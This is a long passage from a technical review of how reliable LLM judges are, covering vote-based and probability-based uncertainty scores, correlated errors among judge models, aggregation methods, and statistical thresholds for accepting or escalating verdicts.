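Mistakes shared by almost the whole panel are the hardest to find by counting votes. Ba and colleagues therefore repeated the test on items where at least 80% of the judges chose the same option. On a panel of five, the vote share for these items can only be 80% (4–1) or 100% (5–0). The vote-based scores had trouble separating right from wrong verdicts on these items, and SCUR had the highest average AUROC on all five benchmarks.

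A stricter version compared only items with identical votes. For example, an item on which four judges outvoted a fifth was compared only with items on which the same four outvoted the same fifth. Vote entropy is then the same for every item in a group, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, as is that of Dawid–Skene estimation. The average AUROC was 0.610 for predictive entropy, 0.621 for the judges' average uncertainty, and 0.693 for SCUR. Given a right and a wrong verdict with the same votes, SCUR therefore picks out the wrong one about 69% of the time.

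The team also selected items on which the panel's average probability for one option was at least 0.8, so that even predictive entropy was low enough to mark them as safe. On these items, SCUR still had an AUROC of 0.676 on Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.596 for the best of the other scores, but its AUROC on LLMBar was only 0.539. Some confident mistakes leave no sign in the votes or the probabilities, so no score built from these can detect them.

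### Repeated verdicts from one judge

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested the calibration of judges that wrote out their reasoning and then chose the better of two responses. They ran each judge ten times on every pair, used the majority's share of the ten verdicts as its confidence, and compared this with two methods that need less computation.

The first is stated confidence, where the judge writes a number from 0 to 100 next to its verdict. The other is a linear probe, a small formula that turns a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model (its hidden state) into a probability that the verdict is right. The team trained one probe for each judge on 4,000 labeled pairs, minimizing the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one). Training on this average, called the Brier score, encourages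 calibration, because if verdicts of a certain kind are right 70% of the time, the single probability that gives them the lowest score is 0.7.

The tasks closest to factual questions were the pairs from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The rest covered mathematics, programming, instruction following and people's preferences. The table gives the expected calibration error for MMLU-Pro and GPQA, in percentage points.

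| Questions | Judge | Majority of ten runs | Stated confidence | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 8B | 13.2 | 14.7 | 4.1 |
| | Llama 70B | 16.0 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| | Qwen 32B | 19.9 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| GPQA | Llama 8B | 17.3 | 16.9 | 4.7 |
| | Llama 70B | 26.2 | 13.7 | 7.2 |
| | Qwen 32B | 12.5 | 13.7 | 6.7 |

The probe was best in every row. The majority share takes about ten times as much computation as either alternative, but it was often less accurate than asking the judge for its confidence.

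Radharapu and colleagues also report that repeated verdicts made the Llama judges overconfident and the Qwen judges underconfident, so no single correction, such as subtracting ten points, would suit both. In mathematics, Qwen was right on about 96% of the pairs, but its majority confidence was off by an average of 29 points. With accuracy that high, average confidence could be at most about 4 points too high, so most of the vote shares must have been far too low.

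Calibration was best at about ten runs for most models, and with more runs they tended to become more overconfident. Calibration also depended on how much randomness the runs had. It was worst at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks its most likely next word, so the runs are nearly identical and almost every vote is unanimous whether or not the verdict is right.

The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they learned from 4,000 labels and the vote shares used none. The same labels could have been used to measure how often a 7–3 or 10–0 vote was right for each judge. Replacing the vote shares with those measured rates would probably have removed much of the error.

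Probes require access to the inside of the model, and a developer who retrains the judge may have to retrain the probe. On RewardBench, a fairly easy test made up largely of chat replies, the six main judges' probes were off by 7 to 19 points, while the judges' stated confidence was off by only 1 to 8.

Stated confidence is well calibrated on easy tests partly because judges tend to report high confidence. A version of Llama 8B trained as a judge had 84% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.7 points on RewardBench, but 55% accuracy and an error of 26.3 points on the harder JudgeBench. A judge that reported a little over 80% confidence in nearly every verdict would produce roughly these numbers. Good calibration on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on a harder set.

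### More consistent models can be more misleading

A model that gives the same verdict every time has a vote share of 1.0, but consistency and accuracy don't always improve together. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) studied this in models answering questions rather than judging answers. In a university course, 53 participants had models answer GPQA and competition mathematics questions 50 times each.

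On GPQA, the runs of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with each other more than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, with an average vote share of 0.89 against 0.82, but GPT-4.1's majority answer was right slightly less often (48% against 52%). At least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs agreed on about three quarters of its results, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 36% for GPT-4.1 mini.

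Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of newer models, with 48 GPQA questions and ten runs each. Among answers with at least 80% agreement, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong on 36% and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 20%. Errors in GPQA's answer key may make all these figures too high, but they can't easily explain why models differ on the same questions.

Agreement still correlated with being right in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding also compared agreement with the model's stated confidence and with the probability it gave to its own answer being true. The correlations were 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability, too close to tell apart with so few questions. Averaging the ranks of all three gave about the same correlation as agreement alone but cut the calibration error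 from 30 points to 13.

### When token probabilities stop working

Ba and colleagues found that the judges' probabilities ranked verdicts better than their votes did, but other studies find the opposite. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini check claims and summaries against source texts and return its analysis and verdict in a structured format. The probability of the verdict was above 0.999 at least 99.4% of the time, so it hardly varied. Its AUROC for detecting wrong verdicts was 0.37 on SummEval, a set of news summaries, and 0.52 on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. Agreement among five separately sampled lines of reasoning did better, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.58.

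Radharapu and colleagues compared AUROCs on JudgeBench but did not report calibration errors for token probabilities. Across seven judges, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.64 for the probability of the output, from 0.47 to 0.69 for stated confidence, and from 0.52 to 0.71 for the probe.

Written reasoning is the likely explanation. On LLMBar and LLMEval², Ba and colleagues told their judges to reply with a single letter and no explanation, so any doubt could show up in the probability of that letter. A judge that has already written a paragraph in favor of one verdict is almost certain to give that verdict next, so the probability then mostly measures whether the verdict fits the paragraph. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by running the same panel with and without written reasoning.

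According to Qi and colleagues, as of March 2026 Anthropic's Claude models did not provide probabilities, and OpenAI's models did not provide them when reasoning was on.

Their own method looks for contradictions in what the judge wrote by checking whether the steps support the final verdict, how evenly the claims divide, and whether the passages the judge quotes are in the source. A simple statistical model, fitted to labeled examples, combines these checks with features such as the number of hedging words. On the same 500 items per dataset, the method had an AUROC of 0.67 on SummEval and 0.74 on FEVER, compared with 0.65 and 0.58 for agreement among five lines of reasoning. It needs one call to the judge instead of five. But it can't detect errors when the judge reasons consistently to a wrong conclusion, and in 59% of the errors on FEVER, at least 80% of the steps supported the wrong verdict.

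The JudgeBench results also show that a confidence measure can be better calibrated without being better at picking out wrong verdicts. For Llama 70B, the probe and stated confidence had nearly the same AUROC (0.581 and 0.580), but the probe's calibration error was 7.7 points, about half the 14.5 points for stated confidence.

Probes can be better at ranking too. Gulati and Wunder had three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters judge mathematics solutions, and compared a probe with the probability of the verdict. If only 5% of the solutions could be checked, using the probe to choose them caught a larger share of the errors in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. When they trained a probe on one dataset and used it on the other, its AUROC always fell. Other settings changed along with the dataset, so the different questions may not be the only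 cause, but a probe clearly needs to be tested again when the task changes.

None of these scores guarantees an error rate on its own. Badshah and colleagues note that a guarantee requires a threshold with a statistical bound, which a hand-picked cutoff lacks.

### Is unanimity the best cutoff?

Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested whether accepting only unanimous verdicts is the safest rule. The task was very different, predicting which of two versions of a web page would do better in a real trial with customers (an A/B test), and the study comes from a company that sells such predictions. Gemini 3 Flash voted 16 to 20 times on each of 330 trials. The table shows how well its predictions agreed with the results, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa). The last column includes only trials with a statistically significant winner.

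| Rule | Coverage | Kappa, all trials | Kappa, significant trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every majority | 100% | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| At least 80% of votes | 49% | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Unanimous | 25% | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Requiring a clear margin helped, but requiring unanimity halved the coverage again without improving the predictions. The confidence intervals are wide, so unanimity might be somewhat better or worse than the table suggests.

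Dooskin then applied the unanimity rule to 109 trials held back for this test. The judge was unanimous on 33, and kappa was −0.10, slightly worse than chance. It was right on 25 of the 33, but always choosing the new version of the page would have been right on 31. The result is inconclusive under a rule the study fixed in advance, because a reliable test would have needed about 140 unanimous predictions. An earlier run was also unanimous on 31 of these trials and made the same prediction as the later run on each, so running the judge again would not have exposed the mistakes.

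## Why do judges agree on wrong verdicts?

Suppose each of five judges is right 80% of the time, but a misconception they all learned in training makes them all wrong on the same 10% of items. Their errors on the remaining items are independent. To reach 80% overall, each judge must be right on eight ninths of those remaining items.

Suppose five judges share a misconception that makes them all wrong on 10% of items, and each judge independently gets one in nine of the other items wrong. Each judge is then right on 80% of the items. All five are right on 0.9 × (8/9)⁵, or 49.9%, of the items and all wrong on 10.0%, nearly always because of the misconception. So 49.9 / 59.9, or 83%, of their unanimous verdicts are right. If the judges were just as accurate but all their errors were independent, the figure would be 99.9%.

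With nine such judges, unanimous verdicts are even less reliable.

| | Five judges | Nine judges |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 49.9% of items | 31.2% of items |
| Unanimous and wrong | 10.0% of items | 10.0% of items |
| Accuracy of unanimous verdicts | 83% | 76% |
| Accuracy of split verdicts | 97% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy of all majority verdicts | 89.0% | 89.9% |

Each additional judge makes a unanimous verdict less likely on an ordinary item, because any judge may make a mistake, but all the judges give the same wrong verdict on items affected by the misconception. Wrong verdicts therefore make up a sixth of the unanimous verdicts with five judges and a quarter with nine. Adding judges makes the majority verdict slightly more accurate, but cannot raise its accuracy above 90%.

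Here, a split vote is a better sign that the majority verdict is correct than a unanimous vote is, but only because all the other items are equally easy. Real panels also split on hard items, where the majority is often wrong.

### Error correlation and the effective number of judges

Error correlation measures how far two judges tend to be wrong on the same items. If their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, and both are wrong on a share $b$ of the items, the phi coefficient is

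$$\phi = \frac{b - e_1 e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}.$$

The correlation between two judges' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges are wrong on exactly the same items. In the example, any two judges are both wrong on 11.1% of the items, while independent judges would both be wrong on 4%. The correlation is the difference, 0.071, divided by the variance of each judge's errors, 0.16, which gives 0.44.

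The effective number of judges converts the average correlation between pairs, $\bar\phi$, into a number of independent judges:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\,\bar\phi}.$$

The formula comes from survey statistics. When people in a sample resemble one another, as neighbors often do, their average answer is less precise than the sample size suggests. The formula gives the number of independent answers whose average would be equally precise. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which gives these figures:

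| Judges | Calculation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391) | 1.68 |
| 5 | 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.391) | 1.95 |
| 9 | 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) | 2.18 |

Adding four judges to a panel of five adds less than a quarter of an independent vote. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or 2.56, independent votes.

The effective number describes the precision of an average, so it doesn't show how far to trust a unanimous vote. In the misconception example it rises from 1.80 with five judges to 1.98 with nine, while the accuracy of unanimous verdicts falls.

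It also depends only on pairs of judges, and pairs can be a poor guide to how often all the judges fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined this in 67 models that answered questions. On mathematics, programming and science questions without answer options, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs predicted. No method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on a question that all of them get wrong.

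### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli's May 2026 study used models from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They judged 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. For every item, 100 people had each given a label, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli added RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two replies, as a check on a different kind of task.

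| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The last row comes from a simulation in which each judge kept its own error rates but voted independently of the others. Judges could also be wrong on the same items because those items are hard. To test this on the inference datasets, Kohli estimated the error rates separately for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. This explained only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI. Even with ten levels of difficulty, about two thirds or more of the gap remained on every dataset. But disagreement among people is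 an imperfect measure of which items are hard for models, so difficulty may explain more of the gap than Kohli estimated.

On MNLI, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimous verdicts were therefore more reliable, but about one in 11 was wrong, compared with about one in 5,000 if the judges had made errors independently. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected from independent errors. On 29 of these items, they all chose the same wrong label.

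The effective number barely changed, staying between 2.15 and 2.18, when Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the labels or made the models' output more random. Asking for written reasoning slightly lowered both the effective number, to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy, to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that the judges reason in similar ways and so reinforce the same mistakes, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

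Using models from different companies didn't help much either. The average correlation on MNLI was 0.436 for the two pairs from the same family and 0.389 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Gemini and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of only 0.16, so some pairs are much less correlated than others, but you can't identify them by company alone. A panel with only the best judge from each family had an effective number of 1.93, lower than the full panel's.

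Dawid–Skene estimation and accuracy-weighted voting recovered little of the lost accuracy. Kohli also tried giving less weight to judges whose errors overlapped with others'. This closed about 21% of the gap to independent judges on RewardBench, but on AlphaNLI it lowered accuracy to 86.2%, below a simple majority vote. Removing a judge sometimes worked better than reweighting it. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges from the nine-judge panel did not lower its accuracy, and removing Gemini raised it by 1.3 points.

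The study is a limited guide to factual checking because many of its items are ambiguous. At least 80% of the people agreed on the label for only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. Most of the 51 items that all the judges got wrong were among the most ambiguous, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's "wrong" label. Some of these errors are therefore reasonable minority readings. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 clearer items.

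Language inference also differs from fact-checking because the judge works from a supplied sentence and doesn't need to recall facts, such as whether Johnny Depp voiced a cartoon character. Judges' errors could be more correlated in fact-checking when the judges have learned the same false claim, or less correlated when a good reference answer leaves them little to get wrong.

Finally, the comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to panels, because Kohli used the correct labels to identify the best judge. On MNLI the average judge was 67.5% accurate, so someone who chose a judge at random would have gained 4.5 points, on average, by using the panel instead.

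### Different models, the same mistakes

Models often give the same wrong answers when they answer questions themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

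Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would probably converge on them too. But the overlap in wrong answers was also larger between models from the same company and, even after allowing for this, between more accurate models.

A judge is likely to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. When Kim and colleagues marked models' answers by comparing them with a judge model's answers, models less accurate than the judge scored too high, especially those from the judge's own company. If most models share a mistake, a panel drawn from them will probably accept it.

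A closer match to fact-checking is the experiment by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Pairs of open models, from a set of 15, judged whether the same fixed claims were true. The study rearranges the correlation formula to give the share of false claims that both judges accept:

$$b = e_1 e_2 + \phi\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)},$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are now the shares of false claims that each judge accepts. Suppose both shares are 20% and the correlation is 0.36. The judges then both accept 9.8% of the false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Lowering each judge's share to 15%, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate judge can thus be worth more than a more different one.

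The experiment found much the same. Pairs of models from different families had an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but both models in a pair accepted almost as many of the false claims (8.9%, compared with 9.8%). With a second method of reading the verdicts, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Both methods used probes on the models' internal states, not their written output. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair is better than relying on the two models having different makers.

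How often two models accepted the same false claim depended heavily on the type of claim. Gorbett and colleagues used the models' own yes-or-no output, adjusted for a tendency to say yes. On three datasets, which covered questions about a passage, language inference and the tone of film reviews, 8 to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. On simple statements, such as which of two numbers is larger, the share was below 3%. Half of all the claims were false, and a claim that both models accepted would be more likely to be true in a collection with fewer false claims.

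Judges of very different designs can also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models, which return probabilities and write no text, with three LLMs (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) at grading essays, dialogues and other texts against written criteria. On the 84 most confident errors of Jev, TypeSafe's decision model, 242 of the LLMs' 252 verdicts (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong grade. For Decider, Perplexity's decision model, the figure was 86.5%.

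Judges that all grade too harshly would often agree on a wrong grade by chance. To allow for this, the researchers counted how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong grade to other items with the same criterion and human grade. From these counts, they expected the judges to repeat 50.3% of Jev's errors and 47.9% of the Decider's, but the judges repeated them almost twice as often. More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

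Grading an essay is more subjective than checking a fact, and some of these errors may not be real errors. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts that several people had graded, 62 were on items where those people disagreed. The judges may also have lacked conventions that the human graders knew. Training could be another shared cause of errors, at least for the Decider. Its developers' published code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a model related to one of the LLM judges, to label some of the training data.

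### Why a model of independent votes can be confidently wrong

Earlier sections gave ways to turn votes into a probability by assuming that judges err independently for a given correct verdict. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (ICML 2026) shows that these methods can give a wrong verdict a probability near 1, even when they use each judge's exact error rates.

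In its main example, half of all answers are correct, and three judges have these habits:

| | Accepts correct answers | Accepts incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 28% | 92% |
| Judge 2 | 38% | 3% |
| Judge 3 | 25% | 98% |

Judges 1 and 3 are usually wrong, so their votes count as evidence for the opposite verdict. Suppose judge 1 rejects an answer and judges 2 and 3 accept it. If the votes were independent, judge 1's rejection would multiply the odds that the answer is correct by 8.5, judge 2's acceptance would multiply them by 13.8, and judge 3's acceptance would divide them by 3.8. The odds would then be about 30 to 1, or a 97% probability that the answer is correct.

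The true probability is about 4%. Judges 1 and 3 give the same verdict 93% of the time, while judge 2 almost never accepts an answer that judge 3 accepts. If their votes were independent, judges 2 and 3 would both accept 9.8% of the correct answers, but they both accept only 0.03%. The full pattern of votes occurs for 0.48% of incorrect answers and 0.02% of correct ones, so it is 25 times as likely when the answer is incorrect.

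The example is artificial, since two of the judges are worse than guessing and this pattern of votes appears only once in about 400 answers. The paper therefore also proves that the problem can persist with any number of judges, even when all of them are better than guessing. Suppose a small majority of the panel rejects each incorrect answer, while a large majority accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects the other 10%. A method that assumes the judges are independent treats a large majority for rejection as overwhelming evidence against the answer, so it gets those 10% wrong. If half of all answers are correct, it is wrong 5% of the time with any large number of judges. A method that treated a large majority in either direction as a sign of a correct answer would make almost no errors.

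To use such patterns, the paper borrows the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe how neighboring atoms in a magnet line up. Let $v_i$ be 1 if judge $i$ accepts and 0 if it rejects. Among answers with the same right verdict, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i v_i + \sum_{i<k} \beta_{ik} v_i v_k\Big).$$

Each $\alpha$ describes how readily one judge accepts an answer, and each $\beta$ describes how strongly two judges tend to accept together. Both can differ between correct and incorrect answers. If the $\beta$ values don't differ, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence between judges. If they do, the best rule must also take into account which judges agree with each other.

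In tests on real judges, the model learned these values from the votes without using the correct labels. According to the conference version, accuracy rose from 82% with weighted voting to 91% with the model for deciding whether a passage answers a question, from 69% to 79% for toxic comments, and from 74% to 80% for summaries. The summary task is the closest of the three to factual checking because the bad summaries contained false statements, although these were deliberately generated with a language model.

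These gains seem to conflict with Kohli's conclusion that better aggregation can't overcome correlation. Kohli mainly tested methods that ignore links between judges, and argued, without a test, that more elaborate ones would face the same limit. The effective number measures how much information is in the average of the votes, but the Ising model also uses which judges agree with each other. Neither study tested both approaches on the same panel, so it is unclear whether the Ising model would help with Kohli's nine judges.

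### Modeling a shared cause

Judges may also agree because something other than correctness influences all of them. If every judge gives higher scores to long answers, a long wrong answer will score well with all of them, and averaging the scores won't remove the effect. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes each judge's score as the result of true quality and one or more hidden common causes, such as length or style.

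The version of CARE for numerical scores works in four steps:

1. It calculates how each pair of judges' scores moves together after allowing for all the other judges.
2. It separates links between particular judges from broad patterns that run through the whole panel.
3. It treats the strongest broad pattern as quality and the others as unwanted influences.
4. It weights the judges by how closely their scores follow the quality pattern.

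For yes-or-no verdicts, another version looks for three groups of judges that are independent once quality and the hidden causes are fixed, and estimates both from the groups' joint votes. Neither version requires correct labels. Across 12 benchmarks, Zhao and colleagues report that error fell by at most 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores.

The third step is the weak point. If a false belief affects the judges more strongly than the truth does, the method could wrongly treat the belief as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice against a small set of human ratings when this is a risk.

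Some shared mistakes are impossible to find without outside information. Gorbett and colleagues prove this for two judges that each consider a claim and its opposite. If both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their verdicts look exactly like those of two judges that are right. CARE might reduce the effect of a shared bias toward long answers, since length affects some judges more than others. But if a misconception makes every judge equally confident in the same false answer, the votes cannot reveal it.

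### A panel that helped a little

Correlated judges can still be slightly better together than alone. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests how well AI agents review proposals for changes to large software projects. Judges compare each review with a list of problems and solutions that human experts agreed on. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each judge every item three times, giving nine verdicts per item.

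Two people independently graded 852 items from the same reviews. They agreed on 89.6% of them, and on average a single model verdict agreed with a person's 89.9% of the time.

| Agreement with | Single verdict | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| Second reviewer | 88.5% | 89.7% |

Taking a majority vote removed only about one in eight disagreements with the first reviewer and one in ten with the second. If single verdicts were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of nine would be right 99.9% of the time. Human reviewers also make mistakes, which limits how often the panel can agree with either of them. On the 763 items where the two reviewers agreed, the panel matched them 95.8% of the time.

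In all 32 remaining mismatches, the panel refused credit that both people had given. Random errors would have gone in both directions, so the judges evidently share a stricter standard. A lower threshold for giving credit might correct some of these verdicts, if a few of the nine votes were in favor. Three runs of the same model can easily repeat its mistakes, and *SLR-Eval* warns that high agreement among the runs doesn't establish that they are independent or accurate.

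The small panel in Badshah and Sajjad's experiments improved much more on some sets of answers. Its judges were older and weaker, so they probably made more careless mistakes. A vote can remove these mistakes because they differ from judge to judge.

### What kinds of diversity might help?

Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation between judges, from 0.39 to 0.20, would make nine judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones instead of 2.2. To lower the correlation, Kohli suggests using models with different architectures, models trained as specialists, and panels that include people, but tests none of these. Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest that a different design may not be enough, since their decision models work differently from LLM judges but still made many of the same mistakes.

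Including people is more promising. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 on the three inference datasets, about twice that of the nine models. Kohli drew labels at random from the pooled human answers, so the estimate only approximates a real group. It also doesn't show how much one person would add to a panel of models.

Some shared errors can be exposed by asking judges about both a claim and its opposite. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two judges accept both statements, they are both wrong about one of them, and this can be detected without knowing the correct answer. On the three datasets where 8 to 37% of the jointly accepted claims were false, this check proved that at least 2 to 11% were false. It can't catch a consistent misconception,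 where the judges accept the false statement and reject the true one.

Giving the judges different evidence would address that problem more directly. One judge could rely on memory, another could search for the question, and a third could search for the claim itself or read a specialist source. If all three share a false memory, the two that look things up might still dissent. The web-search experiment by Badshah and colleagues gives some support for this, since search results made Qwen3-8B much more accurate at judging its own answers. But that experiment compared a judge with and without evidence, and didn't test whether judges with different evidence make less correlated errors.

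Kohli, Gorbett and colleagues, Rao and Callison-Burch, and *SLR-Eval* didn't test this either, because all the judges in each study worked from the same material. A direct test would run the same panel of models twice, once with the same documents for every judge and once with different documents for each. Researchers could then compare the judges' error correlations and the accuracy of their unanimous verdicts across the two runs.

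Giving judges different evidence might not help if some of it is worse. Under the formula for shared errors, a judge with a poor source could add more errors by being less accurate than it removes by being less correlated with the other judges. Different web pages may also repeat the same false story. If several sites had copied Germain's hot-dog ranking, five judges could each read a different page and still agree on the wrong winner.

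## When should a verdict be accepted, checked with more evidence or sent to a person?

A developer who can tolerate 10% wrong verdicts can use a labeled sample to set the confidence threshold for accepting a verdict. This is safer than accepting every verdict in which the judge is at least 90% confident, because the judge may be overconfident. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tried the 90% rule on MT-Bench, where judges choose the better of two chatbot replies, and 18 to 25% of the accepted verdicts were wrong.

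### From a labeled sample to a threshold

The procedure works with any confidence score:

1. Collect answers like those the judge will face later. Run the judge on them and record each verdict and its score.
2. Have people label the answers, which shows whether each verdict is right or wrong.
3. Pick a threshold. Count the verdicts that it accepts, $m$, and the errors among them, $k$.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, and use the threshold only if the bound is within the limit.

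The fourth step is necessary because the measured error rate, $k/m$, may be low by luck. The statisticians C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the usual bound in 1934. It is the error rate $u$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}u^j(1-u)^{m-j}=\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is 0.05 for an assurance of 95%. The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true error rate were $u$. At any higher rate, a result this good would turn up less than 5% of the time. For a threshold fixed in advance, at least 95% of all possible samples give a bound that is no lower than the true error rate.

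In the simplest case, the sample of accepted verdicts contains no errors, and the equation is $(1-u)^m = 0.05$. If the true error rate were 5%, 58 accepted verdicts would all be right with probability $0.95^{58}$, or 5.1%, and 59 with probability 4.8%. A developer who wants 95% assurance that the error rate is at most 5% therefore needs a sample of at least 59 accepted verdicts with no errors. Each error in the sample raises the number required.

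| Errors among accepted verdicts | Verdicts needed for a 5% limit | For a 10% limit | For a 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 29 | 14 |
| 1 | 93 | 46 | 22 |
| 2 | 124 | 61 | 30 |
| 3 | 153 | 76 | 37 |

With 3 errors in 100 accepted verdicts, the measured error rate is 3% but the bound is about 7.6%. The table counts only accepted verdicts, so if a quarter of all verdicts pass the threshold, getting 59 accepted ones takes about 240 labeled answers.

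### Applying this to a vote share

With five judges, the only possible thresholds on the vote share are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Here are the results of each for the panel in the earlier calibration example, which was right in 80% of its 5–0 verdicts, 65% of its 4–1 verdicts and 50% of its 3–2 verdicts.

| Accept | Verdicts | Errors | Measured error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 5–0 | 500 | 100 | 20.0% | 23% |
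| 4–1 and 5–0 | 800 | 205 | 25.6% | 28% |
| Everything | 1,000 | 305 | 30.5% | 33% |

With a limit of 25%, the developer can accept unanimous verdicts, and with a limit of 30%, 4–1 verdicts as well. A limit of 15% is out of reach. More labels would bring the bound for unanimous verdicts closer to 20%, but no vote is stricter than a unanimous one, so no threshold can bring the error rate below that of unanimous verdicts. On Kohli's nine-judge panel, where about one unanimous verdict in 11 was wrong, a 5% limit would have left nothing to accept. (If a shared misconception makes unanimous verdicts less reliable than split ones, a threshold on the vote share keeps the worse verdicts.)

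Where the judges' probabilities are available, they allow stricter thresholds than any vote does.

### Memory first, then a search, then abstention

Abstaining is wasteful if a quick search would have settled the matter. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues therefore use two thresholds, $t_1$ and $t_2$. The system handles each new answer as follows:

1. The judge gives a verdict from memory. If its uncertainty is at most $t_1$, the system accepts the verdict.
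2. Otherwise, the system searches the web for the question, and the judge gives a new verdict with the results in view. If the new uncertainty is at most $t_2$, the system accepts the new verdict.
3. Otherwise, the system abstains.

To set the thresholds, the researchers run both the memory step and the search step on every labeled answer. For each pair of thresholds, they count how many verdicts the system would accept and how many of those would be wrong. They then choose the pair that accepts the most verdicts among those whose Clopper–Pearson bound is within the limit.

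The uncertainty score is predictive entropy, but the bound would also hold for vote share because it depends only on whether the accepted verdicts are right. A better score raises coverage. Replacing entropy with the output of a small add-on trained to predict the judge's mistakes increased coverage on HotpotQA from 4% to 44% at a 10% limit, but reduced it on TriviaQA from 12% to zero at a 5% limit.

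The table shows coverage, in percent, when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers. Each figure is an average over 100 random splits of 2,000 answers into calibration and test halves.

| Dataset | 5% limit | 10% limit | 15% limit | 20% limit | 20% limit, memory only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 12 | 63 | 91 | 100 | 59 |
| NQ-Open | 0 | 2 | 24 | 82 | 7 |
| PopQA | 0 | 87 | 100 | 100 | 3 |
| HotpotQA | 0 | 4 | 49 | 74 | 5 |

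At a 20% error limit, the second step raised coverage on NQ-Open from 7% to 82%. Part of such a gain can come from the new prompt, as the control with an empty search prompt showed on HotpotQA. Coverage of 100% means the limit excluded no verdicts. With search results, the judge was wrong on only about 12% of the PopQA answers, so accepting every verdict kept the error rate below 20%.

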